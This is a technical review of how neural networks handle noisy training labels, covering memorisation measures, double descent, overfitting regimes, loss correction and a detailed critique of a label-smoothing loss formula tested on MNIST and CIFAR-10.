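### A sign of memorisation in the gradients

*Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) describes a way to observe memorisation as it happens. For each training example, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, which shows how that example pushes the weights. It then subtracts the average gradient and measures how many directions the gradients spread over. This measure, called the effective rank, is e raised to the entropy of the shares of variation along each direction. If the variation spreads evenly over ten directions, the effective rank is 10.

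When half the CIFAR-10 labels were flipped to other classes, the effective rank for ResNet-18 rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels and fell once it had fitted them. In the plotted run, it peaked at epoch 40. The paper's proposed explanation is that correctly labelled examples push mostly in a few shared directions, while wrong labels add weaker pushes in many others. In a comparison of noise levels, the peak rose from about 29 with clean labels to 97 with 60% noise.

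The mislabelled examples account for most of the rise. At the peak, Bathula and Joshi removed one example at a time and recorded how much the effective rank changed. Of the 100 examples that contributed most, an average of 95 had wrong labels, although only about half of all the examples were mislabelled. The average was 94 with the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, so the pattern isn't specific to artificial noise. Correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed very little, which suggests that the method detects wrong labels and not just difficult images.

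The rank is less useful as an early warning. In several settings it began to rise before test accuracy fell, but the paper defines the start of the rise as the point where the rank has made 20% of its eventual maximum rise, which is known only after training ends. For vision transformers, a different type of network, how early the rise came before the fall also depended on the thresholds chosen.

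### Network size and the peak in test error

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels flipped to other classes. As the width increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak near the size at which the network could just fit all its training labels, and then fell again, hence the name double descent. With the original labels, the test error only levelled off around that size instead of rising to a peak.

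Linear regression shows how noise produces the peak, and there the numbers are exact. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analyse a model that fits its training targets as closely as possible and, if several solutions fit equally well, uses the one with the smallest weights. Let u be the number of parameters per training example. For independent inputs of equal variance and a large training set, noise of variance σ² in the targets adds

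σ²u/(1 − u) if u is below 1, and σ²/(u − 1) if u is above 1

to the squared error on new inputs.

| Parameters per training example | Error added by the noise, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 1.01 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

A model with few parameters can't fit each target individually, so it averages out much of the noise. When there are exactly as many parameters as examples, only one set of weights fits every target, and those weights must be very large to fit the noise. With more parameters, many sets of weights fit the targets, and the smallest of these fits the noise with much smaller adjustments. Every entry is a multiple of σ², so the peak where the numbers of parameters and examples are equal disappears if the targets have no noise.

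More data can therefore increase the error before reducing it. A model with 1,000 parameters has an added error of σ² with 500 examples but 9σ² with 900, because the extra examples move it towards the peak. With 10,000 examples, the added error falls to 0.11σ². Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues also found cases of this in neural networks.

Wen and colleagues obtained results consistent with the second descent when they trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. They used seven widths, the largest four times the smallest. Final accuracy increased with width, most steeply among the narrow networks, but accuracy at the best epoch was almost the same for all of them. Width therefore mattered mainly for networks trained past their best epoch. In some runs, accuracy fell and then partly recovered as the network finished fitting its labels, which is a double descent over training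 time.

They also prove a related result for linear classifiers that separate two overlapping clouds of points. If the labels are noisy and the number of parameters per example stays fixed, a classifier that fits every label has an error rate above some positive constant, however many examples it is trained on. The constant shrinks as the number of parameters per example grows. If training stops early, the error rate approaches zero as the number of examples grows.

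ImageNet may be a natural example of this damage. Wen and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network on it for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, and the test loss rose as the network fitted more of the training set. ResNet-18 showed no such damage on the original CIFAR-10 labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's label errors explain the difference. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of parameters per image, which is only about ten for the ImageNet network.

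### How the error grows with the noise

Double descent suggests that a large enough network might avoid the damage altogether. Whether it does depends on where its error rate settles as the training set grows, which Mallinar and colleagues use to classify overfitting as benign, tempered or catastrophic. Regression models exactly at the double-descent peak overfit catastrophically.

To tell the three apart, they plotted the error rate on true labels against the share of wrong training labels, for increasingly large training sets. With a benign method, the curve falls towards zero as the training set grows. For networks that fitted all their labels, the curves approached a straight line with a slope of about one, both on the ten-class version of CIFAR-10 and on two-class tasks. This means that 20% wrong training labels lead to about 20% wrong predictions, as expected from copying. Some of these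 networks were very wide, so size alone doesn't seem to make a fully trained network average on such data.

Mallinar and colleagues analysed kernel regression, a simpler method that matches the training of infinitely wide networks under certain conditions, but had no proof for neural networks themselves. For the kernel that corresponds to ReLU networks (networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged), the error added by noise shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d as the number of input dimensions d grows. Overfitting is tempered for any fixed d and gets closer to benign as d increases.

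Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks. In their task the true label is +1 for every input, and noise flips a share η of the training labels to −1. They rely on earlier theorems showing that long training leads towards networks that fit all the labels with, in a certain sense, the smallest possible weights.

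With one-dimensional inputs, suppose a mislabelled training point lies between two correctly labelled ones. If training has reached a local minimum of the weight size, the network's output changes linearly from −1 at the mislabelled point to +1 at each neighbour. It crosses zero halfway, so new inputs closer to the mislabelled point get the wrong class, as they would from a nearest-neighbour classifier. The error rate is then proportional to η. Without assuming a local minimum, the proof shows only that the error rate lies between multiples of η⁵ and √η.

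In very high dimensions, any two random inputs are almost perpendicular, so the network can fit a wrong label with hardly any effect elsewhere. If η is small enough and the weights are close to the smallest possible, the error rate shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This result requires the number of dimensions to be at least on the order of the square of the number of examples. CIFAR-10 has far too few dimensions, with 3,072 per image and 50,000 training images, whose square is 2.5 billion.

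Kornowski and colleagues tested intermediate dimensions with 500 and 2,000 training examples. As the dimension increased, the error curve changed gradually from a straight line to one near zero, at lower dimensions than the theorem requires. With η close to 0.5, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimension they tried. Networks with 50 and 3,000 units gave nearly the same curves, whereas width did affect the results on CIFAR-10.

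The theorem from Harel covers deeper networks in moderate dimensions. It concerns networks whose connection weights are all 0 or 1 and whose units are either on or off. The limit of 2η(1 − η) for independent label errors refers to the error rate on noisy test labels, and it translates directly into one on true labels. A classifier with error rate e on true labels disagrees with noisy labels at a rate of

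η + (1 − 2η)e.

Setting this equal to 2η(1 − η) gives e = η, a line with slope one. At η = 0.2, the 32% error rate on noisy labels therefore corresponds to 20% on true labels.

The result holds both for a network picked at random from all those that fit the training labels and for the smallest such network. Neither choice involves gradient descent, so the training method need not be the cause of the copying. If the errors may depend on the input, Harel proves only an upper limit of 39% disagreement with noisy labels at η = 0.2. The theorems apply only to networks at least 16 layers deep and considerably wider than usual, and they don't cover networks with ordinary weights.

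### A hundred random labels for every correct one

All these results concern networks that fit their labels, but a network can learn to classify without fitting them. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples to the MNIST training set for every correctly labelled one. A convolutional network trained on this mixture still reached an accuracy of about 91%.

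The result is less paradoxical than it seems because the random labels come from all ten classes, so on average 10 of every 100 are correct. Adding the original label gives 11 correct labels out of 101, or a = 0.109, while each wrong class has 10 out of 101, or 0.099. The accuracy confirms that the labels were drawn this way. If the added labels had come only from the nine wrong classes, the true class would have had 1 label in 101 and each other class about 11, and a network that learned the most common label would have been wrong almost every time.

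| Behaviour at a = 0.109 | Accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, c = 0.99 | 11% | 6.06 |
| Averaging | 100% | 2.22 |
| 0.1 on every class | 10% | 2.30 |

An accuracy of 91% is much nearer to averaging than to copying. But an averaging network would have a test loss of 2.22, barely better than the 2.30 of a network that gives every digit the same probability. It would give the true digit a probability of 0.109 and each other digit 0.099, so it would make the right prediction with almost no confidence. Its loss alone would make it look useless. Temperature scaling could correct most of this underconfidence.

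The true class's small lead is usable because there are so many labels. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. After the dilution, the labels on images of sevens would include about 66,000 sevens and 60,000 of each other digit. This lead of 6,000 is far larger than the chance variation of a few hundred. For a single image with 101 labels, the expected lead is only 11 to 10, and the chance variation in each count is about 3, so the network has to pool labels across many images to find the true class. It also has little opportunity to memorize individual labels, because fitting so many is difficult, and is impossible where the same image appears with different labels.

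Rolnick, Veit and colleagues also found that heavier dilution requires a larger set of correctly labelled examples. By comparison, the MNIST networks of Ketha and Ramaswamy had a much higher clean rate of 0.28, but they trained on one fixed label per image until they fitted nearly all the labels, and their accuracy was only about 30%.

### How many correct labels a noisy dataset is worth

For two classes, theory gives a price for the noise in terms of data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, derive it for training with loss correction, which changes the training loss to undo the effect of a known flip rate η. The corrected loss for an example is

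[(1 − η) × (loss on the given label) − η × (loss on the other label)] / (1 − 2η).

At η = 0.2 this is 4/3 times the loss on the given label minus 1/3 times the loss on the other. Suppose the loss is A for the true label and B for the false one. The given label is correct with probability 0.8, so the average corrected loss is 0.8(4A/3 − B/3) + 0.2(4B/3 − A/3), which equals A. So on average the network trains on the loss for the true labels.

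The correction removes the bias but magnifies chance variation. Dividing by 1 − 2η multiplies the variance of the loss by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)². The uncertainty of an average over D examples depends on the variance divided by D, so D noisy labels are worth roughly

D(1 − 2η)²

correct ones. At η = 0.2 the factor is 0.36, and 50,000 noisy labels are worth about 18,000 correct ones. Simply deleting the 10,000 wrong labels would leave 40,000, so not knowing which labels are wrong costs a further 22,000. Matching 50,000 correct labels would take about 139,000 noisy ones. At η = 0.4 the factor is only 0.04, and at 0.5 the labels are worthless.

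The formula comes from upper bounds on the error, so it describes how the need for data grows but doesn't give an exact conversion between noisy and clean labels. It doesn't apply to a network that copies, whose error rate stays near η however much data it gets. Subramanyam and colleagues replace (1 − 2η)² with the simpler (1 − η)², which overstates the value of noisy labels and would make the 50,000 labels at η = 0.2 worth 32,000.

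Their experiments corrupted text, not class labels. They trained small language models on datasets of three sizes and altered half the tokens (words or parts of words) in up to half of the samples. With Q as the share of unaltered samples, they fitted a loss term proportional to 1/(D^β Q^γ) and found γ to be 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for predicting the next token. They considered these values far below the theoretical exponent of 1 or more. But the theoretical exponent applies to the effective amount of data, which here is D × Q^(γ/β), so it should be compared with γ/β. With the fitted values of β, that ratio is about 0.69 for translation and 1.01 for next-token prediction. Altering half the samples was therefore like losing 38% of the data for translation and half of it for next-token prediction, which is close to what one would expect if the altered samples were nearly worthless.

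### Data augmentation

Training on randomly altered copies of the images, known as augmentation, makes wrong labels harder to fit one by one, as happened with ResNet-110, so it may push a network towards averaging. Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* that it also has a drawback. They bound how far a network trained on noisy labels can end up from the best achievable loss on correct ones. The bound has one term for the number of training steps and one for the noise, and augmentation adds a third, proportional to the average distance between an image and its altered copy. For a given tolerance on the loss, the bound therefore allows less label noise with augmentation than without it.

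This is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem, because a looser upper bound doesn't mean a higher loss. The added term measures only the distortion of the images and leaves out the benefit of making wrong labels harder to memorise. The bound also assumes that the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate local minima, but the training loss of a neural network is not convex.

The experiments are more favourable, at least for symmetric noise. Zheng and Teng summarise tests by Pereira and colleagues (2022) in which well-chosen augmentation substantially improved accuracy with symmetric and asymmetric noise, even at a noise rate of 80%. The best augmentation varied with the dataset, and many choices made the results worse. With ten classes, averaging can withstand symmetric flips at any rate below 90%. Zheng and Teng find success at 80% surprising because they apply the usual 50% limit, which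 holds for two classes.

Augmentation helped little, and sometimes hurt, when the label errors depended on the content of the image. Similar images then tend to share the same wrong label, so a network that averages over them will learn the error.

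## How the clean rate and the smoothing together set the loss

The loss of a copying network depends on the clean rate a and the confidence c. Hard targets push c towards 1 throughout training, whereas smoothed targets hold it at a value the experimenter chooses. In October 2020 Chen and colleagues used this to predict the test loss from the clean rate and the smoothing weight alone, without fitting any constants to data.

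### Where training stops

Suppose a training image labelled "frog" has a smoothed target of 0.91 for frog and 0.01 for each other class. Gradient descent moves each class's score in proportion to the target probability minus the network's current probability. If the network gives frog 0.60, the difference is 0.31 and the frog score rises. At 0.91 the difference is zero, and at 0.97 it is -0.06, so the score falls. With a hard target of 1, the difference stays positive at every probability below 1, so the score keeps rising.

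The loss is lowest when the outputs equal the target probabilities. For target probabilities qₖ and outputs fₖ, the cross-entropy exceeds the target's entropy by Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/fₖ). Since ln x is at least 1 − 1/x, this sum is at least Σ (qₖ − fₖ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The excess is zero only if every output equals its target.

*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) gives two conditions under which that argument extends from one image to a whole training set. The same input must never appear with two different labels, and the network must be flexible enough to produce any set of probabilities for each training input. The smoothed loss is then lowest only when the output for every training image equals that image's own target. Kudo notes that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet meet the first condition, while a dataset in which several doctors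 diagnose the same patient doesn't. Conflicting labels for one photograph would push the network towards averaging their targets.

Kudo also trained a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at smoothing rates from 0 to 0.9. At each rate, the network gave the same output for all training images with the same label, as it should if every output equals its smoothed target.

A network trained to this point gives probability p to the labelled class and (1 − p)/(M − 1) to each other class, even when the label is wrong.

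### The loss against true labels

Chen and colleagues now assume that new images get the same outputs as training images of the same class. The test loss is then the earlier copying formula with the smoothing weight p in place of the confidence c,

−a ln p − (1 − a) ln((1 − p)/(M − 1)).

Its derivative with respect to p is (p − a)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative below p = a and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at

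p = a.

The number of classes doesn't affect this result. It enters the loss only through the term (1 − a) ln(M − 1), which raises the curve by the same amount at every p.

The table gives the loss for ten classes. The p = 0.999 column represents training with hard targets, stopped when the confidence reaches 0.999.

| Clean rate a | p = 0.999 | p = 0.91 (s = 0.1) | p = 0.82 (s = 0.2) | p = 0.55 (s = 0.5) | Best loss, at p = a |
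|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 3.64 | 1.90 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 0.50 | 4.55 | 2.35 | 2.06 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| 0.20 | 7.28 | 3.70 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.26 |

The common choice of s = 0.1 is almost ideal when 5% of the labels are wrong. When half are wrong, it gives a loss of 2.35, worse than the 2.30 of a network that puts 0.1 on every class. The clean rate needed to match this uniform guessing is about 0.51 for s = 0.1 and about 0.75 for p = 0.999. A network whose p equals the clean rate a never does worse than uniform guessing.

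Within each column, the loss rises linearly with the share of wrong labels. Each additional percentage point of wrong labels adds one hundredth of the gap between the score of the labelled class and the scores of the others. This gap is ln(p(M − 1)/(1 − p)), so the increase per point is 0.091 at p = 0.999, 0.045 at p = 0.91 and 0.024 at p = 0.55. Stronger smoothing makes the line flatter but raises the loss at a = 1, where the formula reduces to −ln p.

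Chen and colleagues list preventing the infinite loss at p = 1 as the main benefit of smoothing, though a minor one. Real training never quite reaches that point.

The price of a wrong choice of p is the difference between the loss and its minimum,

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)),

and it isn't the same in both directions. At a = 0.8, a weight of 0.99 costs 0.43 above the minimum, while a weight of 0.61, equally far away on the other side, costs only 0.08. Someone who is unsure of the clean rate, and thinks it is above one half, should therefore smooth somewhat too much rather than too little.

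The best smoothing rate is s = (1 − a)M/(M − 1), which is 0.222 for a = 0.8 and ten classes. If an experimenter made the noise by replacing a share r of the labels with randomly chosen classes, the best smoothing rate equals r (0.2 when 20% of the labels are replaced), because a then depends on r through the same formula by which p depends on s.

For any p above 1/M, smoothing a copying network leaves its accuracy unchanged at a and removes only calibration error. Temperature scaling could do the same for an unsmoothed network after training, so within this theory the only advantage of smoothing is that it needs no separate step. In practice, accuracy changes with the smoothing weight, which the theory can't explain.

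### A test set with the same errors

Chen and colleagues also work out the loss for a test set whose labels have the same clean rate as the training labels. They consider this more realistic for standard datasets, because the same people usually label both sets.

The network still gives probability p to one class, the copied training label. The noisy test label is that same class at the agreement rate from the copying experiments,

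A = a² + (1 − a)²/(M − 1).

Whenever the labels differ, the test label is one of the classes with probability (1 − p)/(M − 1). The loss is therefore the earlier formula with A in place of a,

−A ln p − (1 − A) ln((1 − p)/(M − 1)),

and the same derivative puts its minimum at p = A.

| Clean rate a | Best p, M = 2 | Best p, M = 10 | Best p, very large M | Best loss, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.53 |
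| 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.644 | 0.640 | 1.43 |
| 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.378 | 0.360 | 2.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.278 | 0.250 | 2.18 |

The best p now depends on the number of classes, because two wrong labels are more likely to match by chance when there are few classes. This dependence is weak when the clean rate is high, and the best p approaches a² as the number of classes grows.

With a = 0.8 and ten classes, tuning the smoothing on held-out data with noisy labels would select p = 0.644. Against the true labels, that weight gives a loss of 1.00, compared with 0.94 at p = 0.8. The extra 0.06 can be avoided by solving the agreement formula for a, which recovers 0.8 from the tuned value of 0.644, and setting p to the result.

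The derivation assumes that the errors in the two sets are independent once the true class is known. Human errors probably violate this, since Wei and colleagues found that they depend on the particular image. If a certain kind of blurred frog tends to be labeled "cat" in both sets, the copied label will match the test label at a rate higher than A, and the best p on that test set will be higher. In the extreme case where similar images always share a label, right or wrong, training without smoothing would give the lowest loss on that test set.

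### A test set with smoothed labels

Some labels are uncertain without being wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a film that some readers take as praise and others as sarcasm. For such tasks, they treat the smoothed target as a belief about how people would label the input, and score the network against test targets smoothed with the same p as in training.

With two classes, the class that the network favours gets a test target of p if the training label was right and 1 − p if it was wrong. On average the target is

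w = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p),

and the loss is −w ln p − (1 − w) ln(1 − p). All three losses have this form. In the other two, w is a fixed number, a or A, and the loss is lowest when p equals it. Here w changes with p, so that rule no longer applies, and the minimum has no closed formula.

An expansion around p = 1/2 shows what happens. Let x = 2p − 1, so that x = 0 is the uniform target and x = 1 is no smoothing. Substituting p = (1 + x)/2 gives w = (1 + (2a − 1)x)/2, and the loss becomes

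ln 2 − ½ ln(1 − x²) − ½(2a − 1)x ln((1 + x)/(1 − x)).

As a series in x, this is

ln 2 + (3/2 − 2a)x² + (7/12 − 2a/3)x⁴ + …

The coefficient of x²ᵏ in the series is 1/(2k) − (2a − 1)/(2k − 1), which is positive when 2a − 1 is below 1 − 1/(2k). This limit is lowest at k = 1, where it requires a < 3/4. So if a is below 3/4, every coefficient is positive, and any move away from the uniform target raises the loss. The best target is then 0.5 for each class, and the network learns nothing from the labels.

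Above a = 3/4, the best p moves quickly away from one half. It is about 0.84 at a = 0.8 and about 0.96 at a = 0.9, both higher than a. With more classes the change is a sudden jump, as Chen and colleagues found numerically. Solving the formula for ten classes gives a jump at a clean rate of about 0.477, where the best p rises from 0.1 to about 0.48 as the clean rate increases.

The losses at two values of p measure success at different tasks, because changing p also changes the test targets. At p = 1/2 every test target is an even split, so the network predicts an even split and the loss is ln 2 (0.693) whatever the clean rate. The prediction is perfect, but the targets carry no information about the class. A weight of 0.7 at a = 0.7 gives a slightly higher loss of 0.713, although the same network is clearly better against the true labels, with a loss of 0.611 compared with 0.693. The higher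 loss is therefore not a reason to give up on labels that are 70% correct.

The threshold at 3/4 disappears if the test targets are held fixed as the smoothing changes. Suppose that people give the more common reading of a sentence 90% of the time, and that 70% of the training labels show that reading. The average test target for the class the network favours is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, whatever the smoothing, and the loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of p = 0.66.

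### Unequal error rates

Real labelling errors affect some classes more than others. A noise matrix T describes them, where Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an image of true class j gets the label i. Each column adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the clean rate of each class. Chen and colleagues pair T with a smoothing matrix S, where Sᵢⱼ is the target probability for class i when the label is j. With M classes, ordinary smoothing sets each diagonal entry of S to p and every other entry to (1 − p)/(M − 1).

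If all classes share one weight p, the loss against true labels depends on T only through the average of its diagonal, because every mislabelled image gets a probability of (1 − p)/(M − 1) for its true class, whichever wrong label it has. With equally large classes, the best p is therefore the average clean rate. This result is exact for a copying network with a single weight. Chen and colleagues present it as an approximation for cases where T is hard to estimate, such as ImageNet, where the matrix for 1,000 classes has a million entries and the dataset has only about a million images.

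The single weight leaves the loss higher than it could be. In the CIFAR-10 labels that Wei and colleagues collected, a single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, which gives a best p of 0.82 and a loss of 0.87. If every error swapped a class with one fixed partner, as often happens with trucks and automobiles, a target of 0.82 for the label and 0.18 for the partner would lower the loss to 0.47.

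All images with the same label k get the same output, and the loss is lowest when that output equals the mix of true classes among them. If the classes are equally large, the best smoothing matrix for any T therefore gives these images a target for class j of Tₖⱼ divided by the sum of row k of T. This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a label given the class into the probability of the class given the label.

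Chen and colleagues give S = T instead, and take this as a sign that smoothing is equivalent to forward correction, a form of loss correction. Their loss formula uses the entry for "class j becomes label 1" where their own definition requires "class 1 becomes label j". The two entries are equal for symmetric noise, so the slip has no effect there, but for one-sided errors the formula gives the opposite of the right answer. An example of one-sided errors is a task with only airplanes and automobiles, in which 30% of the airplanes are labeled "automobile" and every automobile is labeled correctly.

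| Training label | Best target (airplane, automobile) | Target from S = T |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| Automobile | 0.23, 0.77 | 0.00, 1.00 |

An image labelled "airplane" is always an airplane, so its target needs no softening. Of every 13 images labelled "automobile", 3 are airplanes, so that target should give airplane a probability of 0.23. These targets give a loss of 0.35, compared with 0.42 for the best single weight, p = 0.85. Setting S = T softens the target for "airplane" and makes the target for "automobile" hard, so the mislabelled airplanes have an infinite loss.

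The calculation is similar when the test set has the same noise matrix. An image of class i gets training label k with probability Tₖᵢ and, independently, test label l with probability Tₗᵢ. Multiplying these probabilities and summing over the classes gives entry (l, k) of TTᵗ, where Tᵗ is the transpose of T. The best target for training label k is column k of TTᵗ, scaled to sum to 1. If all labels are equally common, the columns already sum to 1, so S = TTᵗ.

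Chen and colleagues write S = ½TTᵗ. The factor of one half can't be right, because the columns would add up to 0.5 and so wouldn't be probabilities. It also contradicts their own result for symmetric noise. With ten classes and a = 0.8, each diagonal entry of TTᵗ is 0.8² + 9 × 0.0222², or 0.644, which matches the best weight they derive separately. The factor would reduce this to 0.322. The same factor appears in their formula for a single weight under general noise, which should be the average of the diagonal of TTᵗ, not half that average.

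They also describe the solution for noisy test sets as a symmetric matrix, which holds only if all labels are equally common. In the airplane example, the best target for an image labelled "airplane" assigns 0.30 to automobile, because 30% of airplanes in the test set are labelled "automobile". But the best target for an image labelled "automobile" assigns 0.16 to airplane.

### Do new images behave like training images?

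Every formula so far rests on the assumption that held-out images behave like training images with their true labels restored. Chen and colleagues calculate the loss on the training images themselves, scored against correct labels, and take it as an estimate of the loss on new ones. They justify this with a bound from statistical learning theory,

loss on new inputs ≤ loss on the training inputs + C,

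where C depends on the complexity of the network and falls as the number of training examples grows. They consider C very small for datasets of 10,000 examples or more.

The usual measure of complexity in such bounds is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a type of classifier can attach every possible pattern of two labels. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that the VC dimension of modern networks is typically much larger than the number of training examples, which makes the bound vacuous. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses a simpler version as an illustration, in which the gap between the error rates on training and new data is at most about the square root of the number of parameters per training example. Chen and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 network has 1,000,000 parameters. With 50,000 training images and a constant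 factor of 1, the bound would be 4.5, but the gap cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take ten billion images.

An experiment gives a firmer reason to reject a small C. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, an Inception-type network with about 1.6 million parameters perfectly fitted 50,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, so its test error rate was about 90 percentage points higher than its training error rate. If C depends only on the type of network and the number of examples, it must cover this case and so be at least 0.9. When the same network was trained on the true labels, without augmentation or other regularization, its test accuracy was 85.75%. That is an error rate of about 14%, whereas the bound allows up to 90%.

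A small C would contradict the rest of the theory. The derivation assumes that the network fits all its noisy labels, so its error rate on those labels is zero. If C were close to zero, its error rate on new noisy labels would also be close to zero, which is impossible at a = 0.8 because 20% of the new labels are wrong at random. Also, the bound limits only how much worse the network does on new images, so even a small C wouldn't prevent it from doing better by averaging.

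More refined bounds depend on the weights that training finds. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one family, PAC-Bayes bounds, has given informative limits for networks of the size used on MNIST. But *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) constructs linear classifiers and neural networks, trained by gradient descent, for which any two-sided bound of the general type behind C is provably almost vacuous. Even an informative bound wouldn't be enough here, because the theory needs the two losses to be nearly equal.

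The copying experiments support the assumption better, and one result from Nakkiran and Bansal is even closer to what Chen and colleagues need. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with the random pattern of confusions and compared its confusion matrices on the training and test images as training went on, using the true classes for both. The two matrices stayed close throughout. Neither showed many of the wrong labels early on, when the network hadn't yet fitted them, but both did later. A kernel method on MNIST behaved the same way when they varied the strength of its regularization instead of the training time. The similarity between the training and test confusion matrices therefore doesn't seem to depend on the network fitting every label, although the formulas with p do.

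Other methods, such as the lookup table with a majority vote, do not follow this pattern. If a network averaged over its training targets instead of copying them, it would give the true class of a new image a probability of ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)/(M − 1). At a = 0.8 and M = 10, its loss would be 0.22 without smoothing and 0.44 at p = 0.8, the best weight for a copying network. Whether to smooth thus depends on whether the network is assumed to copy or average its targets, as well as on the clean rate.

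Ordinary mistakes cause a further discrepancy, because the network gets some new images wrong even when all its training labels are correct (a = 1). The Inception network reached 89.31% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels with augmentation. By the earlier formula for a copying network that also makes ordinary mistakes, its accuracy at a = 0.8 would be about 71.7%. Replacing a with 0.717 in the loss formula moves the best p to 0.717 and raises the best loss from 0.94 to 1.22. For the better of the two fully connected networks in the same experiments, which reached 53.35% on clean labels, the best p would be 0.44.

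Chen and colleagues leave open whether smoothing can lower the loss when no labels are wrong. Their formula gives no benefit in that case (a = 1). But the same substitution, with an accuracy of 89.31% in place of a, gives a loss of 0.97 at a confidence of p = 0.999 and 0.58 at p = 0.91. Smoothing therefore lowers the loss of a network that makes mistakes with full confidence, even if its labels are all correct.

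The formulas assume that a network is equally confident in its prediction for every new image, with confidence p whether the copied label is right or wrong. The copying experiments didn't test this assumption, and it may not hold. Suppose that at a = 0.8 a network trained with p = 0.91 keeps that confidence when it is right but has a confidence of exactly 0.6 in each wrong prediction. Its loss is then 0.70 instead of 1.00. That is below 0.94, the lowest loss the formula gives for any p, because the network's confidence now helps distinguish its right predictions from its wrong ones.

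## How the formula compares with networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested their loss formula by training networks at many combinations of clean rate and smoothing weight. The formula has no constants to fit, so both the shape and the absolute level of the measured loss test it. In their plots, both appeared to match the formula's predictions. But their accuracy measurements contradict the copying assumption behind the formula.

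### The training runs

The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet18, reported as having 1,000,000 parameters, although the standard version has about 11 million. Every network trained for 100 epochs by stochastic gradient descent, with a momentum of 0.9, batches of 128 images, a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights). On CIFAR-10, the learning rate was halved after 50 epochs and again after 75. The aim was to get as close as possible to convergence on the training set, because the formula describes a network whose outputs equal its smoothed targets.

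In the main runs, they flipped training labels to other classes and left the held-out labels clean. They varied a and p over a grid and give its spacing as "0.01/0.1 for a and p", which could mean that the spacing differed between the two variables or between the two datasets. If p moved in steps of 0.1, the grid had hardly any points with weak smoothing. In a second set of runs, they also corrupted the held-out labels, independently and at the same rate, and varied p at clean rates of 0.5 and 0.95.

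### Agreement on the loss

Chen and colleagues judged the agreement from plots and gave no average error or other numerical measure of fit. They compared colour maps of the predicted and measured losses, one pair for each dataset, and found them very similar. They also plotted slices at two clean rates, where the measured loss followed the predicted curve in both trend and level, and they report similar agreement at other clean rates. The predictions also agreed well with the runs that used noisy held-out labels.

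The colour maps test the formula only coarsely. At p = 0.9 the predicted loss ranges from 0.11 when all labels are correct to 4.06 when a tenth of them are correct, so an error of 0.2 would be hard to see. The maps also cannot test the formula at p = 1, because the predicted loss there is infinite and the measured loss depends on how long the network trained.

Much of the map would also look right for a network that doesn't copy. The table compares copying with averaging for ten classes, assuming that either network would make no mistakes with clean labels.

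| Smoothing weight p | Copying, a = 0.8 | Averaging, a = 0.8 | Copying, a = 0.5 | Averaging, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.20 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 2.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.30 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 1.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 2.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1.37 | 0.23 | 3.41 | 0.70 |

As p approaches 1/M, the targets become uniform, and any network that fits them has a loss close to ln M, whatever it has learned about the images. The losses of averaging and copying networks separate only as the smoothing gets weaker. The averaging loss keeps falling as p rises, while the copying loss starts to rise once p passes a. At a = 0.5 and p = 0.9 the gap is 1.5, which would be easy to see in a slice. So if the measured slices followed the predicted curve up to weights of about 0.9, these networks weren't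 simply averaging.

The runs with noisy held-out labels provide less new evidence than they seem to. In the formula from Lemire Paquin and colleagues, the expected loss on noisy labels depends only on the loss on the true labels and the sum of the losses for all ten classes. If the network gives one class a probability of p and splits the rest evenly, that sum is the same whichever class it favours. At a = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the formula gives a loss of 3.28 on noisy labels, of which the sum contributes 2.26. These runs therefore test whether the outputs have the assumed form and recheck the true-label loss, but they don't test copying separately.

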